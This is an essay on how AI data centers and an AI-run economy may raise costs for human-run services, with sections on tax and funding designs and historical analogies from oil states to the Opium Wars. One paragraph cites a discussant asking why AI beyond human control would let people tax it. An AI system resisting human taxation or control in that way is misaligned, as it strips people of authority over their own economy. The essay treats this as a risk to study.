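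Evidence of higher wholesale prices, which utilities pay to generators, is more consistent. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, simulates the American power system with and without data centers. It attributes a 2 to 6 percent rise in average wholesale prices to data centers, and a rise of more than 10 percent in the region that includes Virginia. The simulation holds the supply of power plants fixed, so it leaves out any plants that companies built in anticipation of data centers.

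Data centers' effect on power prices is clearest in PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in future years. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $325 in the latest auction, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). PJM's independent market monitor attributes 9 percent of the total wholesale cost of power in the first seven months of 2026 to data centers' effect on these payments, Utility Dive (2026) reports.

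Much of that cost comes from data centers that haven't been built yet. They accounted for $6.2 billion of the $16.4 billion total in the December 2025 auction, according to Utility Dive. So customers may pay for AI's expected demand even if some of these data centers never open.

Forecasts are even less certain. Kay and colleagues calculate that wholesale electricity prices could be 20 percent higher by 2028 with moderate data-center growth, and 50 percent higher if companies build every data center they have announced and run them all constantly. Generation makes up about half of a household bill, so the bill would rise by roughly 10 to 25 percent. Goldman Sachs expects a smaller effect on electricity costs, an increase of 6 percent between 2026 and 2027 and another 3 percent by 2028, according to Fortune (2026).

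### Chips, land, specialists and capital

Memory chips are a near-textbook example of the resource movement effect. The same factories can make ordinary memory for laptops or high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, but high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much factory capacity per unit of storage. As AI companies bid for supply, manufacturers switched to making more of it. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand, and the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for conventional memory would rise by more than half in the first quarter of 2026. A school that replaces its laptops pays those prices even if it never uses AI.

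Competition for land is mostly local. A thousand new data-center sites of 500 acres each would occupy less than 0.1 percent of American farmland. But companies want sites near large power lines and fiber-optic cables, often on the edges of cities, where a growing town might also want to build a hospital or school.

AI companies have taken specialists from at least one human-run sector, universities. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 percent of new PhDs in AI went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Universities couldn't match the salaries or the computing power. Electricians could become scarce in the same way, because data centers need many of them during construction and each takes four or five years to train.

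Capital could eventually become the hardest input to obtain. In Forethought's equation for machines that build machines, a machine that copies itself once a year and has a 10 percent chance of wearing out earns its owner 90 percent a year, measured in machines. Few investors would then lend to a school district at 4 percent, unless they expected machines to lose value quickly. Even a much smaller rise in interest rates, from 4 to 8 percent, would increase the yearly payments on a 30-year loan for a $20 million school from about $1.16 million to $1.78 million. Today's interest rates also depend on inflation and government borrowing, so it is hard to tell how much AI has contributed.

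### A fixed budget buys less

Suppose the law guarantees a school system $100 million a year. It spends $80 million on staff, $2 million on energy and $18 million on everything else. If energy prices rise 50 percent and salaries have to rise 10 percent, the same schooling costs $109 million. With its budget still at $100 million, the system can afford only about 92 percent of what it provided before.

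Salaries account for $8 million of the extra cost and energy for $1 million. Data centers would therefore have to raise electricity prices enormously to hurt a school as much as a modest rise in pay would. If AI instead put people out of work and school salaries fell 10 percent, the schools could provide about 7 percent more schooling, even with the higher energy prices. Energy matters far more to a protected greenhouse or steelworks.

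Adjusting the schools' budget for general inflation may not help, because AI could make many consumer goods cheaper while schools become more expensive to run. If consumer prices fell 2 percent a year and the schools' costs rose 1 percent, an inflation-adjusted budget would buy about 45 percent less schooling after 20 years.

### Reserving quantities instead of money

A law can instead reserve a quantity, such as one teacher for every 20 pupils, a certain amount of electricity or a particular area of land. British Columbia has restricted about 4.6 million hectares to farming and related uses since 1973. A data-center company can't build on that land without an exemption, however much it offers. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut power to large new users, including data centers, before it cuts off households in an emergency.

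Texas's pause on grid approvals for data centers is a less targeted protection. It limits new demand but doesn't reserve any electricity for schools or hospitals, so existing users could still bid against each other. The benefit may also disappear when approvals resume.

Reserving a fixed quantity of a resource for the human-run sector still costs money. Suppose a school has the right to buy 10,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year at $100 each, and the market price rises to $500. The reservation is then worth $4 million a year to the school, and the supplier gives up that much revenue. If the school can resell the electricity, it may turn down the heating and spend the proceeds on something else, which makes the reservation just another source of income. If it can't resell, AI companies have more incentive to lobby to end the reservation as the market price rises.

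Guaranteeing one input also doesn't secure the others. A required teacher–pupil ratio achieves little if nobody applies for the jobs at the salary offered, so the government has to pay whatever it takes to fill them. Reserving quantities therefore protects a service from rising prices by passing the risk to taxpayers.

An alternative is to make data centers pay their own costs. Under the White House's voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, large operators are expected to fund the power plants and grid connections they need. The pledge was expanded in July 2026, and the White House said it then covered 80 percent of the electricity delivered to American homes and businesses, according to HEC Paris (2026).

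If data centers paid only for power lines, households would still pay more for electricity. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, model 38.9 gigawatts of announced Texas data centers by 2030. In their model, household electricity costs 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in the peak season. About a third of the increase comes from transmission charges and the rest from higher wholesale prices. If companies can build gas plants beside the data centers, the total increase falls to 0.92 cents.

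### When new supply ends the squeeze

How much prices rise depends on how quickly supply can grow. A rough formula is

price increase ≈ increase in demand at the old price / (supply response + demand response),

where each response is the percentage by which the quantity changes when the price changes by 1 percent. If AI adds 10 percent to electricity demand and both responses are 0.1, the price rises about 50 percent. If companies have time to build power plants and the supply response reaches 2, the price rises only about 5 percent.

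Texas has had something like the second outcome so far. It has the second-largest concentration of data centers in Kay and colleagues' data, but those data centers added less than $1 per megawatt-hour to its wholesale electricity price, compared with about $5 in the region around Virginia. Kay and colleagues think this is probably because Texas has built new power supply faster than any other state.

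Other users can keep using as much electricity as they do now only if supply grows each year by at least as much as AI's consumption does. Suppose AI uses 3 of every 100 units today and doubles its use every year, about as fast as its electricity costs grew in 2025. If total supply grows 2 percent a year, everyone else's consumption falls from 97 units to 82 within three years. If supply grows 7 percent a year, they still have more than 98 units after three years, but only about 83 after four. Faster construction only delays this loss if AI's demand keeps doubling.

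In Binder's model of an industrial explosion, the first doubling of electricity generation takes about four years, but the machine economy eventually builds its own power plants quickly. Electricity shortages could therefore be worst early in the boom, before construction catches up with AI's demand. The supply of well-located land would not grow in the same way, so competition for it could keep getting worse. A human-run sector could then have more electricity than before but still struggle to find somewhere to build.

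### Could AI price people out of necessities?

Kulveit and colleagues describe a much worse outcome, absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as total economic output grows. If AI systems can also use these resources more productively than people can, there will be constant economic pressure to take them from human uses.

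Nothing in the electricity data comes close to this. If Zhou and colleagues' increase of 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour applied all year, a Texas household that uses 14,000 kilowatt-hours would pay about $230 more. That would hurt a poor family, but most households could afford it. Energy use is also far from its natural limits, given how much sunlight reaches the earth.

The mechanism is still plausible for land. Solar developers in the American Midwest often offer farmers several times the rent that corn land earns. If AI-run firms wanted vastly more electricity, they might outbid food producers for large areas of land. Landowners would grow richer as land prices rose, and they could use the income to buy food. The danger would be greatest for people who lived on wages or fixed payments and owned nothing that AI systems needed. Whether Kulveit and colleagues' scenario happens therefore depends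 at least as much on who owns the resources as on how scarce they become.

The Bengal famine of 1943 shows that a boom can price people out of food. Between 2 and 3 million people died, although the economist Amartya Sen estimated in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that the food supply was only about 5 percent below the previous five-year average. War spending had raised incomes in Calcutta, and the price of rice rose several times over while rural laborers' wages lagged far behind. Historians dispute Sen's harvest figures, but few deny that the price rise was deadly for people whose pay did not keep up.

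Calcutta's industrial workers and government employees mostly survived, partly because the government and employers supplied them with cheap rice. This rice was set aside for them, while rural laborers had only money to buy food with. Officials gave the Calcutta workers priority because war production depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this kind of dependence.

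## Who pays for protection when most taxes come from AI?

A government can shield schools and courts from rising costs only while it is able and willing to pay for them. Fast growth makes paying easier. Suppose protected human-run services cost 10 percent of GDP and the government raises their funding only with inflation. If GDP grows 10 percent a year after inflation, the same funding takes up much less of GDP after 20 years:

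10% / 1.10^20 ≈ 1.5%.

The saving is far smaller if pay has to keep up with average income. Suppose wages make up 70 percent of the cost. If pay rises as fast as GDP, wages stay at 7 percent of GDP while other costs fall from 3 percent to about 0.4 percent, so the services still cost 7.4 percent of GDP. If pay rises 5 percent a year, the services cost 3.2 percent of GDP.

In Restrepo's model, wages in the rest of the economy stop rising, so a school would not need to match average income to compete with other employers. It might still have to raise pay, because average income comes mostly from capital, and a person with a large dividend or a generous public transfer might refuse to teach 30 children for today's salary. Pay in protected work could then have to follow average income.

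### What taxes on work could still cover

Most public revenue now comes from people's work. In the United States, about half of federal revenue comes from the personal income tax, a third from payroll taxes, and about 9 percent from taxes on corporate profits. Some of the income tax falls on dividends and capital gains, so work accounts for roughly three-quarters of federal revenue. In the average OECD country, personal income taxes and social insurance contributions raise about half of revenue. Consumption taxes, which people pay largely out of their wages, raise about 30 percent.

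Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that a government could raise by taxing work:

maximum revenue / GDP = w / (1 + ε × w).

Here w is labor's share of income, and ε is the percentage by which people work more when their take-home pay rises 1 percent. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of GDP when labor's share is 60 percent, and 9.5 percent of GDP when labor's share is 10 percent. Reaching these maximums would take tax rates of 77 and 95 percent. An ordinary rate of 30 percent would raise 18 percent of GDP in the first case and 3 percent in the second.

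Taxes on work may not bring in fewer dollars, even if labor's share of income shrinks. After 20 years of 10 percent growth, GDP is 6.7 times as large. If labor's share falls from 60 to 10 percent over that time, total wages are still about 12 percent higher than at the start. At unchanged rates, taxes on work would then cover a subsidy that rose only with inflation, but would fall far short of one that kept pace with average income. Part of the revenue would also be circular, because the government would be taxing salaries it pays.

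The rest would have to come from taxes on the AI-run sector, which would have plenty of income. It is more doubtful that a government dependent on those taxes would keep spending them on human judges and teachers.

### Would the government still want to pay?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government has less reason to serve its citizens when it depends on them less. They cite research that traces public schooling and wider voting rights to states' need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education to build up their economies, and both countries later became democracies.

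If this argument is right, some protected jobs are at greater risk than others. Human nurses cost the government money but pose no danger to it. Human judges and police officers can refuse to carry out an order, so a government that wanted fewer limits on its power would have a reason beyond cost to replace them.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the same reasoning to companies as well as states. They argue that powerful organizations invest in people because people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power. Once AI brings in the money, parents may still want human teachers, but nobody with money has an economic reason to fund the schools. Countries also compete, so a government that taxes its AI companies to support people could fall behind one that lets them reinvest everything.

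However, governments also spend money without expecting an economic return. Rich countries pay large pensions to people who will never work again, and politicians rarely dare to cut those pensions because pensioners vote. Drago and Laine accept that votes give people power, so the disagreement is about whether votes are enough when people are no longer economically useful. Pensioners are an imperfect test because they paid taxes for decades and their working children support their claims.

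*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) makes another version of the argument and proposes taxing the text that AI models process and produce. It urges governments to pass the tax soon, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But the tax would make governments more dependent on AI for revenue, which is the condition the paper warns about. The paper also claims that most citizens of three oil states, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman.

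### The evidence from oil states

Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that lives largely on income from a resource instead of taxes on its people. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested whether such income makes governments less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Ross measured reliance on oil by fuel exports as a share of GDP, which was 46 percent in Kuwait and 19 percent in Venezuela in 1995. He found that, after accounting for income, religion and other differences, countries that relied more on oil were less democratic five years later. At Kuwait's level of reliance, the estimated effect was a reduction of about 1.5 points on a democracy scale from 0 to 10.

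Ross considers several explanations. Governments with oil money can tax people lightly, so people may demand less say in how they are governed. They can buy support with jobs and services, or pay for more police. Oil-based growth may also fail to bring the social changes, such as wider education, that tend to produce democracy. The tax explanation is the most doubtful for the Middle East. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation there had provoked revolts but little pressure for democracy.

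Comparing countries with each other can mislead, because poor institutions may both make a country reliant on oil and keep it autocratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no systematic tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals.

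Andersen and Ross, in *The Big Oil Change*, use the same data and accept that this may be right for the period before the 1970s, but they find that oil had a pronounced negative effect on transitions to democracy from about 1980. Their explanation is that in the 1970s governments in developing countries captured oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies. If they are right, oil harms democracy only once the government controls the income from it. The effect may also vary by country. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource income helped them industrialize, and that oil revenue arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

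A less democratic government may still pay for services. Drago and Laine quote political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that such rulers can go back to repression, and that AI surveillance could remove the threat that made them generous.

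The Gulf states also offer a rough precedent for protected jobs. Roughly four in five employed Kuwaiti citizens work for their government, and oil largely pays for their jobs. These jobs have lasted for decades though they aren't very productive, which counts against the prediction that a rentier state will stop paying for them. But the money depends on the ruler's decisions. After the oil price collapsed, Saudi Arabia's king cut public employees' bonuses and allowances in 2016, then restored them by decree the following year.

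Influence seems harder to keep than income. Ross cites Jill Crystal's research on Kuwait and Qatar, whose rulers depended on merchants for revenue before they had oil. Oil made the rulers less accountable to the merchants. In Crystal's account, Kuwait's merchants largely gave up their say in government, and in return they kept and even increased their wealth.

### Norway had its institutions first

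Norway is the usual counterexample. In Ross's ranking, fuel exports made up 13.5 percent of its GDP, slightly more than Iran's share, yet it is one of the world's most stable democracies. When it struck oil in 1969, it already had a long-established parliament, a competent civil service, independent courts and a free press. The government taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and invests its oil income abroad through a fund now worth around $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per citizen. Under a rule parliament adopted in 2001 and later tightened, governments aim to spend only about 3 percent of the fund a year on average.

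The order of events mattered in Norway because voters could already hold the government to account when the oil money arrived. Rich democracies are in a similar position with AI, while an autocracy that became rich from AI would have to build the institutions that let voters do this afterwards. But Norway is only a partial test, because its government still needs people to work. The oil fund pays for roughly a fifth of public spending, and high taxes on wages and purchases pay for most of the rest.

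### How AI income differs from oil income

Norway can tax oil profits at 78 percent because a company can't take the oil field with it. An AI company can serve the same customers from data centers in another country. It can also transfer its software to an affiliate where taxes are low, as Irwin and colleagues note of multinational firms, and it can lobby against the tax. The company's buildings, power plants and customers are much harder to move than its reported profits, so taxes on land, electricity or sales would be harder to avoid.

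Oil also sells for far more than it costs to extract, at least from the best fields. Economists call the excess a rent, meaning income above what makes the investment worthwhile. A government can take most of a rent without discouraging investment, but a 78 percent tax on an ordinary return would stop companies from building data centers. How closely AI resembles oil therefore depends on competition. A few dominant AI companies might earn large rents, while many competing ones might earn only enough to pay for their chips and electricity.

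Many countries will be in the position of the oil producers before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept most of the profits. Andersen and Ross's result suggests that this would spare them the political effects of rentier income, but their governments would also lack the money for protection. If those governments did capture the income, they would have less reason than oil states to develop their people's skills for the future, because oil runs out, whereas Drago and Laine expect AI to keep improving.

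### Taxes on tokens and compute

Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens, the units AI companies usually charge by, at a percentage of their price. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue. Businesses would pay no tax on AI they use to make other products, because taxing their inputs would distort production.

Cloud companies would count the tokens and report them to the tax office. If they couldn't verify the count, the AI company would pay a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to stop oil companies from understating their revenue. The last resort would be to inspect the model's internal workings. Irwin and colleagues admit that only such inspections would work today, and that firms could avoid the tax by running open models on their own machines.

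They prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations because better software can produce the same answer with half the computation, which would halve a tax on operations. They argue that a tax on tokens would stay the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but they propose a percentage of the price, and token prices have been falling by more than 90 percent a year. Revenue from a percentage tax would grow only as fast as customers' spending on tokens.

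The tax would also raise very little at first. Korinek and McKelvey put sales of AI services in the United States at about $164 billion in 2025. A 10 percent tax on all those sales would raise $16 billion, or about 0.05 percent of GDP, and exempting businesses would leave only a fraction of that. The tax could not pay for a court system, let alone schools and care, until people spent far more on AI.

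A legislature could repeal the tax, and a foreign government could force it to. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues hope that a group of countries acting together, or a market as large as the EU, could resist such pressure.

A tax on owning compute falls on the machines. Korinek and Lockwood advise against relying on one while people still consume most of what the economy produces, because it would discourage companies from building productive capital. AI companies would welcome that advice, and Korinek discloses that he is an unpaid member of the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, an AI company. But the advice follows from a standard 1971 result in tax theory. Apart from repeal, the main threat to the tax's revenue is that companies could build their next data centers elsewhere.

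### Taxes on consumption and capital

Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to replace taxes on work. A consumption tax falls on wages, dividends and inherited wealth when people spend them, and a constant rate doesn't penalize saving. Americans pay about 25 percent of GDP in taxes and consume about two-thirds of their income, so a consumption tax that replaced all other taxes would need a rate of about 37.5 percent.

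The owners of AI companies could shrink this tax base simply by reinvesting their profits. If consumption fell from two-thirds of income to 20 percent, the rate needed to raise the same share of GDP would be 125 percent. Korinek and Lockwood therefore think governments may eventually have to tax AI systems' capital directly. They compare this to deciding how much to harvest from a growing forest:

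K(t+1) = (1 − τ) × G × K(t)

human consumption = τ × G × K(t).

In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest case, the best tax rate on capital owned by AI systems equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent a year. If that capital would grow 20 percent a year without the tax, a 4 percent tax slows its growth to 15.2 percent and a 10 percent tax slows it to 8 percent. The 4 percent tax raises less money for the first 15 years and more in every year after that. If people are less willing to wait for future consumption, the best rate in their example rises to about 11 percent.

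The AI systems themselves might withdraw the money that pays for protection. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why AI beyond human control would let people tax it. He is much less worried if people are still in control, since most countries already tax profits, dividends and capital gains. He also argues that taxing the owners of capital can make the economic system seem more legitimate, which may be worth some lost growth. He would use part of the revenue to subsidize work, including unpaid tasks that people find meaningful, instead of relying on a universal basic income. Korinek and Lockwood would pay people without requiring work unless work has benefits that people fail to consider, such as social connection or political stability.

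Land is the closest equivalent to an oil field. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing it more heavily, along with radio spectrum, satellite orbits and mineral deposits, because taxing them doesn't reduce their supply. An AI company that leaves a country can't take the land with it, so landowners' main defense would be to persuade the legislature to lower the tax.

### Public ownership

A government that owned shares in AI companies would receive more money as those companies grew, without having to raise tax rates. Korinek and Lockwood describe this as insurance, because the shares would become valuable just as AI replaced most work and wage tax revenue shrank. If AI achieved less than expected, the shares would earn little, but workers' portion of total income would not fall much and ordinary taxes would keep coming in.

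Company managers could still withhold dividends and reinvest the profits, and a later government could sell the shares. Much also depends on legal details. Alaska's constitution protects the savings in the state's oil fund but not the yearly dividend the fund pays to residents. In 2016 the governor roughly halved the dividend, to $1,022 per person, to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision in 2017.

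Korinek and Lockwood also discuss windfall clauses, in which an AI company promises to share exceptionally large profits. The promise is voluntary, so the company might find a way out of it just as the payments became large. Giving each citizen shares would protect the money from yearly budget votes, but citizens would not have to spend it on human services, and poor citizens might sell their shares early.

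### Endowments for protected sectors

Schools or courts could instead own investments. Suppose a school system costs $100 million a year. The government can either put that amount in its budget or give the schools a $2.5 billion endowment, from which they spend 4 percent at the start of each year and reinvest the rest. The table shows their funding after 20 years of 10 percent annual GDP growth, with all amounts adjusted for inflation.

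| Source of funding | Yearly funding after 20 years | Funding relative to GDP (start = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget that rises only with inflation | $100 million | 15% |
| Budget tied to GDP | $673 million | 100% |
| Endowment in bonds earning 2% | $66 million | 10% |
| Endowment in AI companies earning 10% | $297 million | 44% |
| Endowment in AI companies earning 15% | $723 million | 108% |

An endowment that earns exactly the economy's growth rate still loses ground, because the schools spend part of the return. To keep up, it needs

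(1 − spending rate) × (1 + return) ≥ 1 + GDP growth,

which in this example means a return of at least 14.6 percent. That is possible if the owners of AI companies as a group spend some of their profits. In Forethought's example of machines that build machines, an owner earns 90 percent a year while the number of machines grows only 40 percent. Competition could push returns much lower, and an endowment that held only AI shares could lose most of its value in a crash.

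Cost is the main obstacle. An endowment that pays out 4 percent a year would have to be worth two and a half years of GDP to replace a subsidy of 10 percent of GDP. A government could build a smaller one over time. If it contributed 1 percent of GDP every year for 20 years and the investments earned 15 percent, the endowment would reach about 32 percent of GDP and pay out nearly 1.3 percent of GDP a year. That would cover almost all of the protected services' cost if their funding rose only with inflation, but only about a sixth if pay kept up with average income.

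An endowment of AI shares would also give courts a conflict of interest, because judges would rule on companies whose profits funded their salaries. A broad fund with independent managers would reduce the conflict, but wouldn't eliminate it if AI companies made up most of the stock market.

A sector with an endowment doesn't depend on a yearly funding vote, but a legislature can still tax or seize the endowment. In 2025 the US Congress raised the top tax rate on the investment income of the richest private universities from 1.4 to 8 percent. In November 1789 France's National Assembly took over the Catholic Church's land and promised to pay the clergy from public funds, but the government stopped paying them in September 1794.

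## How did the Great Divergence turn stagnation into subordination?

The French clergy lost their land and then their pay to their own government. A society can also lose control of its affairs to foreigners whose economies have grown faster, as China did in the nineteenth century. From about 1700, income per person rose in north-western Europe while it fell in China and India, and by 1850 the gap was very wide. Historians call this the Great Divergence, after a 2000 book by Kenneth Pomeranz. By 1900 Britain ruled India, treaties with foreign powers fixed China's tariffs, and a British subject ran China's customs service. If China's shrinking share of the world economy caused this loss of control, that would be strong evidence that influence rises and falls with economic share.

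### Growth, stagnation and decline

The usual figures for shares of world output come from the economist Angus Maddison. In his estimates, as quoted by Silicon Canals, China's share fell from a third in 1820 to a twentieth in 1952. China's output rose by about a third over the same period in his figures, so its share fell only because output in the rest of the world grew faster. Between 1820 and 1913, the share of Asia without Japan fell from 56.2 to 21.9 percent, while Western Europe's rose from 23.6 to 33.5 percent.

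China and India started with large shares because they had so many people, as The Wire's *Who Was Most Dominant in World Trade* points out. Before 1820, according to Maddison, most growth in world output went to supporting a larger population.

Maddison's early figures are partly guesswork. Gregory Clark, quoted in Equitable Growth's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy*, attacked all of his numbers for the years before 1820. For China, Maddison assumed that income per person stayed at $600 (in 1990 prices) for centuries. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2018), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, instead estimated it from records of population, farmland, grain yields and industries such as salt and iron. Solar, in *China's GDP*, objected that they had overstated government spending. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021), in *China, Europe and the Great Divergence*, then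 cut their estimates of output per person by about 14 percent for the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) but only 2 percent for the Qing. The table combines the revised Chinese figures with their British estimates.

| | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1840 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's total output (1700 = 100) | 100 | 133 | 156 | 174 |
| China's output per person (1700 = 100) | 100 | 71 | 63 | 58 |
| Britain's output per person (1700 = 100) | 100 | 109 | 133 | 161 |
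| China's output per person relative to Britain's | 66% | 42% | 31% | 24% |

China's total output grew by about three-quarters, but its population tripled, so output per person fell. "Stagnation" better describes the period from 980 to 1620, when output per person showed no lasting trend. Starting the comparison in 1700 makes the later decline look steeper, because a civil war had killed so many people that the survivors had unusually large amounts of land. Measured from 1620, output per person fell by about 26 percent. India's fell by 18 percent between 1600 and 1850, but most of that fall came before 1750, after which output per person nearly stagnated.

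In *Economic trends in Qing China*, Broadberry, Guan and Li (2026) defend the claim that China declined economically against criticism from the economist Thomas Rawski. They put the margin of error for China's population around 1700 at 5 percent, while Rawski puts it at 34 percent. In their central estimates, grain output per person fell from 1,240 jin (a jin is about 600 grams) in the early 1700s to 650 in the 1840s. At the extreme of Rawski's margins, output per person rose slightly, from 764 jin to 777.

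Rawski's result holds only if the early figures overstate farmland and yields and understate population, while the later figures have the opposite errors. Broadberry and colleagues reply that this combination is implausible because population and farmland rose and fell together. Most studies of Chinese wages also find a decline. But a 5 percent margin looks too narrow, since one historian's estimate of the population in 1680 is almost 50 percent higher than Broadberry and colleagues' estimate. The relative decline doesn't depend on this dispute, because even if Chinese output per person had stayed flat, it would have fallen by 38 percent relative to Britain's between 1700 and 1840.

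Historians also disagree about when the gap opened. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, compare Europe's richest countries with the Yangzi Delta, China's richest region, and date the divergence to around 1700. Solar thinks it may have begun in the sixteenth century. Either way, China had fallen behind long before it lost a war to Britain.

### The first Opium War

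In 1839 a Qing official, Lin Zexu, confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium that British merchants had shipped from India in defiance of a Chinese ban. Britain sent a fleet to demand compensation and better access to Chinese markets.

In 1840, China's economy was about five times as large as Britain's by Broadberry and colleagues' figures, which adjust for China's lower prices. Even at the silver exchange rate, it was 3.4 times as large. Mass poverty doesn't explain the defeat either, because China's output was still about twice Britain's after subtracting $400 per person per year, the bare minimum for survival that Broadberry and colleagues use.

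Military technology decided the battles. The Qing army had around 800,000 soldiers on paper, but most served in small garrisons across the empire, and a British force of roughly 10,000 could defeat them one place at a time. British steamships could tow warships up rivers against the current. In July 1842 the British captured Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangzi, and cut the main grain route to Beijing. The Qing government made peace the following month.

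Weak state finances made the Qing slow to respond. In 1712 the Kangxi emperor froze the quota for the tax on adult men, and later emperors were reluctant to raise the land tax. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that government services, measured by soldiers and officials, fell from 7.4 percent of output in 1690 to 2.1 percent in 1840. These services shrank by about half in real terms while the population almost tripled.

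The Qing government recorded revenue of about 45 million taels of silver a year, or £14 million, although local officials also collected fees that they didn't report. Britain's government raised about £50 million a year. More than half of this went to interest on its debts, but borrowing had helped to build the navy that Britain sent to China.

In the Treaty of Nanjing (1842), China opened five ports to British trade, gave up Hong Kong and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars. The payment was about 0.3 percent of China's yearly output but a third of its government's recorded revenue. Britain's advantage came from its industrial economy's ability to build steamships rather than from its share of world output, which was only about 5 percent in Maddison's estimates for 1820.

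### From fixed tariffs to foreign-run customs

A second agreement in 1843 set most Chinese import duties at around 5 percent and exempted British subjects from Chinese courts. Other countries soon won similar terms. Qing negotiators gave up control of the tariff fairly readily because official duties were already low. The loss became serious later in the century, when China wanted to protect its new factories but couldn't raise duties without foreign consent. It didn't fully regain control of its tariff until around 1930. Britain had won the concession with warships, and China couldn't use the size of its economy to reverse it.

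In the second Opium War (1856–60), Britain and France demanded more ports and permanent embassies in Beijing. Technology was only part of the reason China lost. Chinese gunners drove off a British fleet in 1859, but the Qing were also fighting the Taiping rebels in a civil war that killed at least 20 million people and cut off tax revenue from some of the richest provinces. In 1860 fewer than 20,000 British and French troops captured Beijing. China, which had already agreed to legalize opium, then accepted the demands and paid another indemnity.

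The foreign-run customs service began after rebels seized the walled city of Shanghai in 1853 and Qing officials could no longer collect duties there. In 1854, the British, French and American consuls agreed with the local governor that foreign inspectors would collect the duties for the Qing. The government later extended this system to all the treaty ports. Robert Hart, an Irishman who ran the service from 1863, regarded himself as a Chinese official. Customs revenue rose from around 8 million taels in the mid-1860s to more than 20 million by 1890, so foreign management at first strengthened the Qing state.

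Debt turned this management into control. After China lost a war to Japan in 1895, it owed an indemnity of 200 million taels, more than twice its government's yearly revenue. It borrowed the money abroad and pledged its customs revenue as security. Until 1911, foreign inspectors calculated the duties but Chinese officials held the money. When revolution broke out that year, the inspectors took charge of the money too, paid the foreign creditors first and gave Chinese governments what was left.

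### Japan and Siam

Since the 1630s, Japan had allowed only a little foreign trade, under close control. The United States used steam warships to force it to negotiate in 1853 and 1854. By 1866 Japan had accepted terms much like China's, including treaty ports, import duties of about 5 percent and an exemption for foreigners from Japanese courts.

Broadberry and Zhai find that Japan's output per person passed that of the Yangzi Delta, the most developed part of China, only after 1868, when reformers overthrew the shogun's government. The new government replaced the lords' separate taxes with a national land tax paid in cash, conscripted an army and imported Western weapons and machinery. By 1894 it raised nearly as much revenue as China's Qing government from an economy about a fifth the size. Japan defeated China the next year, ended foreigners' exemption from Japanese law in 1899 and regained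 control of its tariffs in 1911.

In Maddison's estimates, Japan had about 3 percent of world output in 1820 and slightly less in 1913, yet it became a great power over that period.

Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent without industrializing, though it had well under 1 percent of world output. In 1855 it signed a treaty with Britain that limited its import duties to 3 percent. King Chulalongkorn later brought tax collection under central control, which strengthened the government. Siam also benefited from lying between British Burma and French Indochina, and in 1896 Britain and France agreed not to send troops into its central region. To stay independent, Siam still had to give up Laos and other territories.

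### India's textile workers had no protection

In India, foreign control came before most of the economic decline. The British East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757 and took over the province's taxes in 1765. *India's De-Industrialization Under British Rule* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2004) puts India's share of world industrial output at about 25 percent in 1750 and 2 percent in 1900. If world industrial output grew about fourfold over that period, as the historian Paul Bairoch roughly estimated, India's output fell by about two-thirds in absolute terms.

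Indian hand spinning was a slow sector in Baumol's sense, because a spinner produced about as much yarn in 1830 as in 1750. The cost disease would raise the price of such work if buyers had no good alternative. But factory yarn was a very close substitute, and the price of one common British grade fell from 16 shillings a pound in 1779 to little more than one shilling in 1830. Indian spinners had to accept far lower earnings or stop spinning. Weavers lasted longer because they could buy the cheap yarn.

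Machines explain only part of the decline. *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th Century India* (2008), a later paper by Clingingsmith and Williamson, finds that the industry shrank most between about 1750 and 1860, and British factories offered little competition for the first few decades of that period. They argue that the break-up of the Mughal empire and more frequent droughts made food more expensive, which forced textile producers to pay higher wages and made their cloth less competitive even before the price of factory-made cloth collapsed.

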